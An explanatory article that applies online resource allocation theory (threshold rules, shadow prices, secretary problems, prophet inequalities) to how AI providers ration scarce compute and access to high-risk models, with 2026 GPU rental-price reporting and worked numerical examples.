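# Allocating scarce AI compute and high-risk model access when requesters' quality is unknown

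## What a provider decides when requests arrive one at a time

Allocating AI compute and model access means deciding who may use a limited supply of computing power, or a model with dangerous abilities, when more people ask than the provider can or should serve. *Compute* is processing power, which AI firms need both to train a model and to run it afterwards (*inference*). The *provider* is whoever controls the compute or the model and decides on requests. It may be a cloud company that rents out chips, a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells the use of its models, or a public body that gives researchers free machine time. A *requester* is a person or organisation that asks for access.

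Requests arrive over weeks and months, and most requesters want an answer soon, so the provider has to decide on each request before seeing the next, with only a rough idea of how much good or harm the requester will do. Computer scientists and operations researchers have studied the core of this problem for over three decades under the name *online resource allocation*, where "online" means only that the decisions are made in sequence. *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (Niazadeh and Udwani, 2026), a tutorial on the field, opens with a cloud platform that assigns machines to incoming jobs without knowing what workloads will follow. Ride-hailing and the sale of advertising slots have the same structure.

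### The formal problem

In a common version of the model, each request has a reward and a size. In *Online Resource Allocation with Stochastic Resource Consumption* (2020), one request arrives per period, and its reward and size are drawn at random from a known distribution. Serving the request earns the reward and uses up capacity equal to the size. The decision maker tries to maximize the total reward without exceeding the capacity. With a single resource, this is the online knapsack problem, in which the items to pack in a bag arrive one at a time.

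An AI provider needs two things that this model leaves out, namely harm and doubt. Each request has a benefit and a possible harm, and the provider sees neither. It sees a signal, such as an application form, an employer's name or a record of past use, and the signal is noisy, because good and bad requesters can send the same one. Write B for the benefit that the provider expects given the signal, H for the harm it expects, and s for the capacity the request would take. The last ingredient is the *shadow price* λ, the value lost elsewhere when a request uses up one unit of capacity. The provider should then say yes when

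B − H > λs.

This is a *threshold rule*, which accepts a request if its value exceeds a cut-off that may change over time. For example, a harmless job worth 50 that needs 10 chip-hours is accepted if each hour would be worth 4 to somebody else, and rejected if each would be worth 6. The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate because λ depends on requests that nobody has made yet, and B and H depend on signals that the requester can shape.

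### Two kinds of scarcity

Compute is *rival*, meaning that an hour of chip time spent on one user is unavailable to another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applied this reasoning to memory chips in a podcast interview, which The Indian Express reported in late 2026 in *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. He objected to home computers holding memory they use five percent of the time while data centres run short. In the inequality above, ordinary compute requests have an H close to zero and a high λ. When servers are idle, λ falls to zero as well, and any harmless request with some benefit is worth serving. Usage tiers and spot prices are tools for managing this kind of scarcity.

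Access to a dangerous capability is scarce because each grant adds a chance that the user will misuse the model, or that the capability will leak to people the provider never approved. One more user of a model that finds security holes may take up very little chip time, so λs hardly matters. A provider can therefore be right to refuse a request even when half its servers are idle, and building another data centre would not change that. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in 2026 is an example.

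The risks also add up differently from chip-hours. Suppose each approved organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking a technique that then stays public. With 10 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and with 100 it is about 63%. The first approval adds a full percentage point to the risk, while the hundred-and-first adds less than 0.4 of a point because the technique has probably leaked already. Compute follows the opposite pattern, since the last available hours are usually the most valuable. Misuse follows neither pattern if each bad user attacks different victims, because every approval then adds the same expected harm. So a cap on the number of users, which resembles a capacity limit, may be a poor proxy for the risk the provider fears.

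### How scarce compute was in late 2026

Rents for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, rose steeply up to October 2026. That month, Wall Street Journal reporters wrote in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* that the hourly cost of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to the data and consulting firm SemiAnalysis. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, so it has some interest in publishing these figures, which come from another data firm, Ornn, but they also show rents rising. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for more than at the start of the year.

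Money did not decide who got chips inside the laboratories. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, by the Journal's account, he told one of his teams that Google had cut their compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal allocation process, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran the company's DeepMind laboratory until August, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

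Rents then fell. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported in late November that Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, down 7% since the end of October but up from $4.55 a year earlier. It linked the recent fall to new American export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant for Chinese customers. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, in early December, cited brokers who suspected that some start-ups had overcommitted. The largest reported drop, 30 to 40% within weeks for multi-year rents on some of the most advanced chips, has the weakest support because it comes from a single executive,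 whom the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* cites from The Information's reporting.

The disagreement may arise partly from comparing different products. According to *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Elon Musk said that rents were rising for large connected clusters suited to training and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. Musk has a financial interest in this market because his company SpaceX leases out chips. On this evidence, compute was still much more expensive than a year before, at least for the B300. But a shadow price that can move by seven or eight per cent in a month makes a three-year commitment somewhat risky for both sides.

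### What a provider cannot take back

Niazadeh and Udwani call allocation decisions "effectively irrevocable" because postponing them is either impossible or has drawbacks of its own. An AI provider can close an account in seconds, but this stops only future use and doesn't undo past effects. Here, an *irrevocable decision* is a grant or refusal whose effects nobody can undo later, even if the provider can withdraw the access itself.

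Allocating a chip-hour is the simplest example of a decision the provider can't reverse. The hour can't be stored, so it is lost whether the chip runs a worthless job or sits idle. A refusal can be just as final. A research group that needed the machines before a conference deadline gains nothing from an approval the week after, and a hospital that wanted to find the holes in its network may be attacked through them before it gets access.

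Knowledge is a worse problem because a provider can't take it back by closing an account. A requester who has used a model to find a flaw in widely used software still knows about the flaw after losing access, keeps any *exploit* (working code that takes advantage of the flaw), and can copy both at no cost.

A provider can limit its losses on compute by starting small. If it gives an unknown research team 5% of the hours they want, it can lose at most that 5%, and it learns something about the team from the results. A trial may not limit the harm from a dangerous capability, because a malicious user might need only one afternoon with it. This favours waiting, since the provider can still approve a refused request next month but cannot usefully take back an approval. However, waiting helps only if the provider will know more by then, and honest defenders go without access in the meantime.

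Some models relax the assumption that allocations are final. Niazadeh and Udwani cover resources that return to the pool after a random period of use, as a GPU does when a job ends, and allocations that the provider can cancel by paying a fee. Both extensions suit compute quite well, but ending or cancelling access to a high-risk model does not recover knowledge that has already leaked.

### What the provider knows about later requests

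Every rule for sequential requests has to balance taking as much value as possible from the current request (greed) against holding capacity back for later ones (hedging). The right balance depends on what the provider knows about future requests. *Function Design for Improved Competitive Ratio in Online Resource Allocation* (2020) lists the three assumptions that most of the literature makes about them: that they are the worst case, that they arrive in random order, or that they are drawn independently from a distribution.

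In worst-case analysis, the provider assumes nothing about future requests and judges a rule by the sequence on which it does worst. The measure is the *competitive ratio*, the share of a perfectly informed provider's result that the rule is guaranteed to reach on every possible sequence. Suppose, for example, that a provider has one block of compute, and that giving a request half the block yields half its value. The first request is worth 10 and would use the whole block. Afterwards, either nothing comes or a second request comes that is worth 40 and would also use the whole block.

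| Rule | Share of the best result if nothing follows | Share if a request worth 40 follows | Competitive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the first request everything | 10/10 = 100% | 10/40 = 25% | 25% |
| Refuse the first request | 0/10 = 0% | 40/40 = 100% | 0% |
| Give the first request 4/7 of the block | 5.7/10 = 57% | 22.9/40 = 57% | 57% |

Splitting the block with a first share of 4/7 gives the best guarantee, because a larger or smaller first share would lower one of the two percentages. Access to a model is harder to split than chip time, but a provider that granted access at random with probability 4/7 would get the same result on average.

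Some papers invert the ratio. *Random-Order Models* (Gupta and Singla, 2020) divides the best possible result by the achieved one, so its ratio of 2 is one half in the convention used here. *Best of Many in Both Worlds* (An and colleagues, 2024) uses both forms. In its small example, with two units of stock and two periods, accepting every offer while stock lasts achieves the optimum on one sequence and half the optimum on the other.

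Gupta and Singla show that in the worst case, with a single place to fill, a rule that does not use chance cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best request's value. Suppose the first request is worth 1. If the rule accepts it, the next may be worth a huge number M, and if the rule refuses it, the next may be worth only 1/M. Either way, the provider gets at most 1/M of the best value. Chance helps a little, because a provider that picks one of n positions in advance, at random, secures 1/n of the best value on average, or one per cent for a hundred requests. No rule can guarantee more when the best request is worth far more than the rest.

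Suppose instead that the values can be anything but the requests arrive in random order. With only two requests, a provider that takes the first gets the better one half the time, and so at least half of the best value on average, whereas in the worst case the same rule guaranteed no share of that value. The provider has to believe that quality and timing are unrelated, which may be false if the best-organised applicants file on the first day or if requesters choose when to apply. Gupta and Singla warn that most known algorithms fail when even one item's position is chosen rather than random.

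A provider with good records knows the distribution of future values, though not the values themselves, so it doesn't need to assume that requests arrive in random order. If the second request in the example arrives with probability q, reserving the block is worth 40q, and the provider should accept the first request whenever q is below one quarter. Neither assumption is strictly stronger than the other. As Gupta and Singla note, the usual model with known distributions requires more information about values but allows requests to arrive in the worst possible order.

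Providers often have a log of past requests but can't be certain it still applies, and for a newly released capability they have no log. *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem* (Kaplan, Naori and Raz, 2019) models the case with a log by showing the decision maker a random sample of the requests in advance. It proves that once the sample is large enough, no algorithm can be optimal for both worst-case and random order, so even a provider with plenty of data has to decide which order to prepare for.

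The competitive ratio is also less useful for risky access. Gupta and Singla assume that each request has a value of zero or more, which the decision maker sees on arrival. A guaranteed share of the best result is a sensible aim under those conditions, but it means much less when a request that looked good can turn out to be worth minus a thousand.

### Willingness to pay, merit and trustworthiness

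So far, "value" has covered several qualities that a requester may not have together. *Willingness to pay* is the most a requester would pay for access, which depends on the requester's wealth. *Merit* is the worth of the work by the provider's chosen standard, such as its benefit to science or the public. *Trustworthiness* is the likelihood that the requester will use the access as declared and keep others from using it. Merit belongs in B and trustworthiness mostly in H. Willingness to pay is at best indirect evidence for B, since it measures only the requester's own gain.

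In 2026, providers screened customers mainly by their ability to pay. Cloud companies moved to multi-year contracts with upfront costs often as high as 30% and sometimes required start-ups to find guarantors, Hindustan Times reported. One Y Combinator-backed start-up needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract, because of the terms on offer rather than any judgment about whether its model was worth training. In larger deals, providers also judged trust, but more informally. After SpaceX agreed to lease capacity to Anthropic in a deal worth up to $45 billion, Musk wrote that nobody he had met at Anthropic had set off his "evil detector".

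A requester who ranks high on one of these qualities may rank low on another. A criminal group might outbid a hospital's security staff for a model that finds software flaws because it expects to extort money from its victims. A doctoral student with the best idea in the field may have no budget, and a bank with excellent controls may want the compute for something trivial. A provider can ask applicants for a budget, a research plan and proof of identity, but faking a research plan costs much less than paying a 30% deposit.

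## One place and applicants of unknown quality: the secretary problem

Suppose a provider can tell which of two research plans is better but cannot give either a numerical score. It has one dedicated cluster to lend for six months, and ten teams will apply in random order. It must answer each team before the next one applies, and a team it turns down goes elsewhere. This is an example of the *secretary problem*, in which someone must choose one candidate from a randomly ordered sequence, seeing only how each compares with those before.

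*Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) gives the standard conditions. There is one position, and the chooser knows how many people will apply. They arrive one at a time, and every order is equally likely. The chooser can rank them without ties, decides by those ranks alone, and cannot return to a rejected applicant. Only choosing the best applicant counts as a success.

As far as Ferguson could establish, the problem first appeared in print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column of February 1960, as a game in which a player turns over slips of paper and tries to stop at the largest number. Mathematicians had already been sharing versions of it for about a decade, and the statistician Dennis Lindley published the first solution in a scientific journal in 1961. By 1989 researchers had modified each of its conditions, which is useful because an AI provider rarely meets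 them all.

### The rule and its derivation

Only a team that beats all earlier teams can be the best of the ten, so the provider can turn down any other. If team number i is such a front-runner, its chance of being the best of the ten is i/10, because the best team is equally likely to hold any place in the order. This chance rises from 20% for a front-runner that applies second to 80% for one that applies eighth. The chance of success from turning the front-runner down and going on can only shrink as fewer teams remain. From some point onwards it is therefore better to accept, so the optimal rule is to skip the first s teams and then take the first one that is better than all before it.

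To find s, write n for the number of teams. The best team applies in position i with probability 1/n. If i is greater than s, the provider reaches that team only if it has accepted nobody earlier, which happens exactly when the best of the first i − 1 teams was among the s that it skipped. The probability of that is s/(i − 1). Adding up the positions from s + 1 to n gives the chance of ending with the best team:

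P(s) = (s/n) × [1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

With ten teams and s = 3, this is 0.3 × (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/9), or 0.399.

| Teams skipped | Best team gets the cluster | Best team was among those skipped | A lesser team gets it by beating all before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 28.3% | 10% | 61.7% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 20% | 43.4% |
| 3 | 39.9% | 30% | 30.1% |
| 4 | 39.8% | 40% | 20.2% |
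| 5 | 37.3% | 50% | 12.7% |

Skipping three teams is best, but skipping four is almost as good, so the provider loses little by getting the cut-off slightly wrong.

For large n, the chance of success depends only on the skipped share x = s/n. The sum in brackets approaches ln(1/x), so the chance of success approaches −x ln x, which has its maximum of 1/e (about 0.368) at x = 1/e. With many applicants, then, the provider should skip about the first 37% and will find the best one about 37% of the time. A random pick from a thousand applicants would find the best one 0.1% of the time.

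With probability s/n, which is 30% for the ten teams, the best team is among those skipped. No later team can beat it, so the provider reaches the end of the list with the cluster still free. It can then leave the machines idle for six months or give them to the last applicant, who in that situation ranks sixth out of ten on average. Skipping fewer teams makes this outcome less likely but raises the chance of stopping too soon at a lesser team.

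### Value and rank instead of the single best

The classical objective gives the second-best team the same value as the worst. That makes sense if only one project can succeed, as in a race to a single discovery, but a provider lending out a cluster would normally be quite happy with the second-best team.

In *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, Bearden (2006) changes the payoff to the chosen applicant's true value. The values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the chooser still learns only whether each applicant is the best so far. If nobody has qualified by the end, the chooser must take the last applicant. The optimal rule is then to skip about the first √n − 1 applicants, or two of the ten teams and nine of a hundred.

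Bearden proved this with calculus and admitted to having no "dinner table explanation" for it. Rearranging the formula for the expected value supplies one. If the provider is ready to accept from position c onwards, the expected value is

1 + 1/(2n) − 1/(2c) − c/(2n).

The term 1/(2c) is the loss from accepting a team after too few comparisons, and it shrinks as the provider waits longer. The term c/(2n) is the loss from waiting so long that the provider may have to take whoever comes last. The two losses are equal, and their sum is smallest, when c is √n. For ten teams, the choice of objective hardly matters, since skipping two gives an expected value of 0.733 and skipping three gives 0.725. For a hundred teams it matters a lot, since skipping nine gives 0.905 and skipping 37, as the classical rule recommends, gives 0.802.

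This advantage depends on the values being evenly spread. If one of the ten teams is worth 100 and the rest nothing, only choosing the best team yields any value, so skipping three is again optimal, with an expected value of 39.9 against 36.6 for skipping two. A provider that expects a few requests to be worth far more than the rest should therefore wait longer than one that expects them to be similar. The classical rule is also the safer choice when the provider has no idea how values are spread. *Online Auctions and Generalized Secretary Problems* (Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues, 2008) points out that the rule secures at least 1/e of the highest value on average, whatever the values are, and that no rule can guarantee a larger share.

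Another possible aim is to minimize the expected rank of the chosen team, where 1 is the best. *Optimal selection based on relative rank* (Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and colleagues, 1964) solved this version for large n. *The Secretary Problem of Minimizing the Expected Rank* (Krieger and Samuel-Cahn, 2009) reports that the expected rank under the best rule tends to 3.869, so even with a million applicants the chosen one ranks about fourth on average. Under this rule, the chooser skips about the first 26% of applicants, then accepts only the best so far until 45% have applied, then either of the best two so far until 56%, and keeps loosening the standard as fewer applicants remain.

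For the ten teams, working backwards from the last gives a similar schedule. The provider skips the first three teams, then accepts a team in position four or five only if it is the best so far, in position six or seven if it is among the best two so far, in position eight if it is among the best three, in position nine if it is among the best five, and in position ten regardless. The chosen team's expected rank is 2.56, compared with 3.03 under the classical rule, if the last team gets the cluster when no team qualifies, and 5.5 for a random pick.

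Much of the loss comes from having to fill the place. Krieger and Samuel-Cahn found a simple rule with an expected rank of 3.928, nearly as good as the optimum. When they allowed the place to stay empty up to 5% of the time, a version of the rule lowered the expected rank of those chosen to 2.987. A provider with an idle cluster is usually better off accepting a mediocre team than none, but a provider of a dangerous model doesn't have that reason to fill the place and can be more selective.

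Bearden cites a 1997 study by Seale and Rapoport in which subjects stopped searching earlier than the classical rule prescribes. He wonders whether they did so only because of the unusual payoff, since stopping earlier is right for someone who cares about the value of the applicant chosen.

### Several clusters to lend

A provider with k identical clusters wants the highest total value from k teams, and it can make some mistakes without losing everything. In 2005 the computer scientist Robert Kleinberg presented a rule that, when requests arrive in random order, secures on average at least 1 − 5/√k of the combined value of the k best requests.

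In the method Babaioff and colleagues describe, the provider divides the sequence of requests into two roughly equal parts. During the first part, it lends out at most k/2 clusters, using the same method on a smaller scale. It then sets the (k/2)-th highest value from the first part as a threshold and accepts every request in the second part that meets it, until the clusters run out.

The √k comes from sampling error. About half of the k best requests should fall in the first part, but chance typically shifts that number by about √k/2, so the threshold is a little too high or too low. As a share of k, this error is on the order of 1/√k. Kleinberg also proved that no rule can shrink the loss faster than this as k grows. Qiao and Zhang, in *Optimal k-Secretary with Logarithmic Memory*, later matched his guarantee with a rule that stores only about log k values. They did this by reducing the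 problem to estimating the k-th largest number in a stream.

For small k, however, the constant 5 makes the guarantee uninformative. With 25 clusters, the guarantee is 1 − 5/√25, or zero, and with fewer it is negative. Albers and Ladewig (2019), in *New Results for the k-Secretary Problem*, note that it exceeds 1/e only from k = 63. They analyse a simpler rule in which the provider skips a sample of requests, uses one of the better ones as a fixed bar, and then accepts the first k requests that beat it.

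| Clusters to lend | Kleinberg's guarantee | Guarantee proved by Albers and Ladewig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 37% |
| 2 | none | 41% |
| 10 | none | 57% |
| 20 | none | 63% |
| 100 | 50% | 75% |

These percentages are for long sequences of requests with the least favourable values. Albers and Ladewig's rule does worst when k requests have almost equal value and the rest are worth nothing, so a provider whose eleventh-best request is nearly as good as its tenth will typically do better.

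Requests for compute also differ in size. Babaioff and colleagues extend the method by ranking requests by value per unit of capacity and setting a threshold from a skipped sample, with adjustments for very large requests. They report a guarantee of 1/(10e), or less than 4%, of the best possible total. This proves that random order is enough to secure some fixed share even when sizes vary, but the guaranteed share is too small to be of much use to a provider for planning.

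### Applicants who wait, return or lose their place

So far the provider has had to answer each request at once, but many teams would wait a week for a free cluster, and even a short wait improves the choice. *How to Hire Secretaries with Stochastic Departures* (Kesselheim, Psomas and Vardi, 2019) cites a 1978 result by Goldys for a chooser who can take either the current applicant or the one just before. The expected rank of the chosen applicant, where 1 is best, falls from 3.87 to about 2.57.

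In Kesselheim and colleagues' own model, each applicant arrives at a random time, stays for a random period and then leaves. The chooser wants the single best applicant and can put off deciding on each one until that applicant is about to leave. Kesselheim and colleagues prove that, when the departing applicant is the best so far, the optimal decision depends only on the time and the number of applicants who have arrived. The more applicants the chooser has seen by a given time, the readier it should be to accept. If arrivals are spread evenly over the period, the chooser should be less ready to accept at a later time for the same number seen, because many applicants must still arrive within a short time. Their stays will overlap, so the chooser can compare them before they leave. When the total number of applicants is large, the number seen so far hardly matters, and a single cut-off time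 does almost as well as the optimal rule.

Vardi (2014), in *The Secretary Returns*, studies applicants who each come twice, with all the arrivals in random order. The chooser must decide about an applicant by the second visit. The optimal rule is to wait until about 47% of the applicants have appeared at least once, and then accept the best applicant so far on their second visit. When there are many applicants, this rule finds the best one 76.8% of the time, more than double the classical 37%. With three visits each, the chance is at least 90%.

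The version with no waiting period, in which the provider accepts the best team seen so far as soon as it returns, still succeeds with probability (2n + 1)/(3n), or 70% for the ten teams. The provider needs to invite back only teams that were the best so far when they first applied, which is about three of the ten on average. A second round for a few front-runners therefore improves the choice far more than any fine-tuning of s.

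Whether applicants will wait depends on who else wants them. *On a Competitive Secretary Problem with Deferred Selections* (Ezra, Feldman and Kupfer, 2020) studies several choosers who watch the same sequence and can take any earlier candidate who is still free, though a rival may take that candidate first. With three choosers, and ties going to the highest-ranked, the highest-ranked chooser wins about 38% of the time, compared with the 37% it could secure by deciding on each candidate immediately. The freedom to wait is therefore worth almost nothing to a cloud company whose competitors also want the best teams. It is worth much more to a laboratory offering a model that applicants cannot get elsewhere.

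A rejected applicant may also turn down a later offer. Ferguson recounts how the astronomer Johannes Kepler, looking for a second wife among eleven candidates, was drawn to the fifth but let friends persuade him to propose to the fourth. She refused because he had waited too long, and he eventually married the fifth.

The problem disappears if the provider can revoke a grant, even if refusals are final. As Babaioff and colleagues note, the provider can then always end with the best applicant by moving the place to each new applicant who is better than the current holder. With ten teams in random order, the cluster would move to a new team about twice on average. For compute, this is feasible if the displaced teams can save their work, though they would lose time and might not apply again. Revocation would not suit a dangerous model, since former users keep what they have learned.

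### When the assumptions fail

The provider must know n to use the classical rule. If it expects ten teams and skips the first three, but twenty apply, its chance of finding the best falls to 31%, when skipping seven would have given it 38%. If only three apply, it rejects them all, because it doesn't know that the third is the last. Vardi explains that a chooser who knows nothing about n, sees each applicant once and does not use chance has to accept the first applicant in case there is no other, and so succeeds with probability 1/n.

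A demand forecast or an application deadline removes much of this difficulty. Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi give a method for computing optimal rules when the number of applicants is random with a known distribution. If each team is equally likely to apply at any moment before a closing date, the provider can skip the first 37% of the period instead of the first 37% of the teams. Neither approach works very well for a newly released model, whose provider has no record of demand and may not have set a closing date.

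Random order is harder to secure, and the 1/e guarantee depends on it, as Kesselheim, Kleinberg and Niazadeh (2015) note in *Secretary Problems with Non-Uniform Arrival Order*. If the ten teams apply from strongest to weakest, the provider skips the three best and ends with the last team, which is the worst. If better plans take longer to write, each team is better than the one before, and the provider takes the fourth, which ranks seventh. The provider could restore random order by collecting all the applications and shuffling them, but by then it could compare all ten directly.

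The provider must also rank the applicants correctly, which it often cannot do from a form and a research plan. It may have predictions to help, such as scores based on each team's earlier work. *The Secretary Problem with Predictions* (2023) shows that hiring the applicant with the best prediction gets close to the best possible value when the predictions are accurate, but that no rule can match this performance and also keep the full 1/e guarantee when they are bad. A provider therefore has to decide how much to trust its scores before it knows how accurate they are.

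Often one person judges the applications and another makes the decision. *The Secretary Recommendation Problem* (Hahn, Hoefer and Smorodinsky, 2019) models a reviewer who sees each applicant and a decision maker who sees only the reviewer's recommendation. The two may value applicants differently, and the reviewer commits in advance to a way of recommending that the decision maker has reason to follow. When both care about value, the reviewer can secure at least 19% of what they could have got by knowing all the applicants beforehand. The decision maker can count only on the value of an average applicant, the same as from a lottery. A provider that relies on a panel of outside experts with its own favourites may therefore end up no better off than if it had drawn lots.

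Under this rule the provider tends to pick a team it has overrated, because it takes the first one that looks better than all before it. The result is some lost research value if the resource is an ordinary cluster, but if it is a dangerous model, the most impressive application may come from an attacker who worked hard on it. The provider also cannot tell from ranks whether all ten applicants are unsuitable. The test from the basic model, B − H > λs, requires estimates of benefit and harm, which ranks do not provide. A provider could first exclude everyone whose expected harm is too high and apply the rule to the rest, but it would then not know n, because it could not tell in advance how many would pass.

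## Many places and a forecast of demand: thresholds and posted prices

A provider that has logged a year of requests can forecast how much future requests will be worth and set its standard before anyone applies, so it doesn't have to turn away the first few applicants to learn what a good one looks like. Inference providers already plan capacity from such forecasts. They size their fleets of chips for the busiest hour and add a margin for forecast error, according to *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026). In this section, the provider is a cloud company with good records of past demand and a fixed amount of capacity to sell over the coming month.

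### Working backwards from the last request

Suppose the company has one block of capacity left and expects three requests. Each request is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the company sees its value when it arrives. The company can find the best plan by *backward induction*, which means solving the last decision first and using the result to solve the one before.

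Nothing follows the third request, so the company should accept it at any value, and its expected value is 0.5. The company should therefore accept the second request only if it is worth more than 0.5. This happens half the time, and the accepted value then averages 0.75. If the company rejects the first request, it can expect 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625 from the last two, so 0.625 is the cut-off for the first. The first request exceeds this cut-off with probability 0.375, and its value then averages 0.8125, so the expected value of the whole plan is 0.375 × 0.8125 + 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.695.

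| Rule | Cut-offs | Expected value | Share of perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | 0.625, then 0.5, then 0 | 0.695 | 93% |
| Best fixed cut-off | 0.455 throughout | 0.659 | 88% |
| Half the expected maximum | 0.375 throughout | 0.651 | 87% |
| Perfect foresight | none | 0.75 | 100% |

The cut-offs under backward induction fall because the company has fewer chances left. A fixed cut-off ignores this but loses little value here. With a cut-off of 0.375, at least one request gets through 94.7% of the time, and the accepted request is worth 0.6875 on average. Backward induction requires the full distribution of each request's value and the order in which requests arrive, and the calculation becomes unmanageable once the company sells several kinds of chip. This kind of fixed cut-off requires only the average value of the best request.

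### Why one number secures half

A *prophet inequality* is a guarantee for a provider that knows the distributions of future values but not the values. The "prophet" is an imaginary rival who sees every value in advance. In the classical version, the requests may have different distributions and arrive in any order, but their values are independent and never negative. A provider that accepts the first request to reach a cut-off of half the expected maximum gets, on average, at least half of what the prophet gets. Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*, traces the inequality to Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston in the 1970s, and the use of a single cut-off to Ester Samuel-Cahn in 1984.

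To prove this, let M be the highest value among the requests, E[M] its average, and T = E[M]/2 the cut-off. Let p be the probability that at least one request's value exceeds T. The value of an accepted request is T plus its surplus over T.

- The company accepts somebody with probability p, so the T part contributes pT on average.
- If no request exceeds T, the block stays free to the end. This has probability 1 − p, so every request finds the block free with at least that probability. Earlier values have no bearing on the current one, so the company collects on average at least a share 1 − p of each request's expected surplus.
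- These expected surpluses add up to at least the expected surplus of the highest request, which is at least E[M] − T, or T. So the surplus part contributes at least (1 − p)T.

The two parts add up to at least pT + (1 − p)T = T, which is half of E[M]. If the block usually sells, the company gets most of the guarantee from the first part, and if it rarely sells, the block is usually still free when a very good request arrives.

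A two-request example in *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally* (2018) shows that the guarantee cannot be improved. Suppose the first request is certainly worth 1, and the second is worth 100 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The company averages 1 whether it takes the first request or waits for the second, and no other rule would help because these are its only options. The prophet waits only when the second request will be worth 100, so it averages 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. As the large value becomes rarer and proportionally larger, the company's share of the prophet's average falls toward one half.

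Zhang also shows that the cut-off need not be exact. In the three-request example, any cut-off from 0.375 to 0.79 secures half of the prophet's value, so the company could set it twice as high as intended without losing the guarantee. At 0.79, however, the company would get only 0.449, because the block would stay empty half the time.

The assumption that requests' values are independent matters more. If a security scare makes many requests valuable at once, the block tends to go to an early request just when later ones are worth the most, and the second step of the proof fails.

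When all requests have the same distribution, the company can guarantee about 74.5% of the prophet's value, and no rule can guarantee more. The rule that achieves this uses the full distribution and lowers the cut-off over time. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, found that the company can guarantee 74.2% if it knows only the expected highest value. It fixes a falling curve of cut-offs in advance and accepts the first request above the curve. The best earlier guarantee using only this number was 63%. A straight line from the expected highest value to zero at the deadline guarantees 69%.

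### Why a fixed price is safer with more places

When the company has several identical blocks to sell, one early mistake no longer uses up the whole supply. In 2011 Alaei proved a guarantee of 1 − 1/√(k + 3) for k blocks, for requests that may differ and arrive in any order. His method uses the same price for everyone but skips some requesters at random to keep a block available for later ones. Chawla, Devanur and Lykouris (2020), in *Static pricing for multi-unit prophet inequalities*, skip no one and set a single price at which the expected share of blocks sold equals the probability that at least one block is left at the end. With one block, this is the price at which it has a 50% chance of selling.

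The simpler method has the better guarantee for small k, but Alaei's overtakes it at around 20 blocks. *Tight Guarantees for Multi-unit Prophet Inequalities and Online Stochastic Knapsack* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2021) improved on both by letting the rule depend on how many blocks are likely to remain. Its guarantees are the best possible against a benchmark slightly stronger than the prophet.

| Blocks to sell | Alaei's guarantee | One fixed price (Chawla and colleagues) | Adaptive rule (Jiang and colleagues) |
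|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 59% | 61% |
| 4 | 62% | 66% | 71% |
| 6 | 67% | 70% | 76% |
| 8 | 70% | 72% | 79% |

With 100 blocks, Alaei's formula gives 90%. A provider that has no forecast and relies on requests arriving in random order can count on about 75% with Albers and Ladewig's rule.

More blocks help because demand becomes steadier relative to supply. Suppose the company has k blocks and many potential customers with the same distribution of values, and sets a price that k of them will pay on average. The number of customers willing to pay it typically differs from k by about √k. If k is 1, the block goes unsold 37% of the time. If k is 100, about four blocks go unsold on average, which is 4% of the stock.

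This unsold share is the most the company can lose compared with the prophet, because the average value per sold block is the same however many it sells, and the prophet's total value is on average at most k times that amount. A fixed price therefore secures at least 63% of the prophet's value with one block, 87% with ten and 96% with a hundred. The general formula is 1 − kᵏ/(eᵏk!), which *Tightness without Counterexamples* (2022) credits to a 2011 paper by Yan.

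### Requests of different sizes

One customer may want five GPU-days (one chip for five days, or five chips for one day) and another sixty. The company then can't compare requests by total value alone and needs the shadow price λ of a GPU-day. To estimate λ, it can rank forecast demand by value per GPU-day, highest first, and allocate capacity in that order until none is left. In this invented example, the company has 100 GPU-days.

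| Forecast demand (GPU-days) | Value per GPU-day | GPU-days the company would serve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 10 | 50 |
| 80 | 8 | 10 |
| 200 | 3 | 0 |

If the company lost one GPU-day, it would turn away a customer who values that GPU-day at 8, so λ is 8. The company should accept a request if its value exceeds 8 times the GPU-days it needs. An urgent job worth 100 that needs 5 GPU-days displaces other work worth 5 × 8 = 40, so the company accepts it. A large batch job that needs 60 GPU-days would have to be worth more than 60 × 8 = 480. It is worth only 300, so the company refuses it, although it is worth three times as much as the urgent job.

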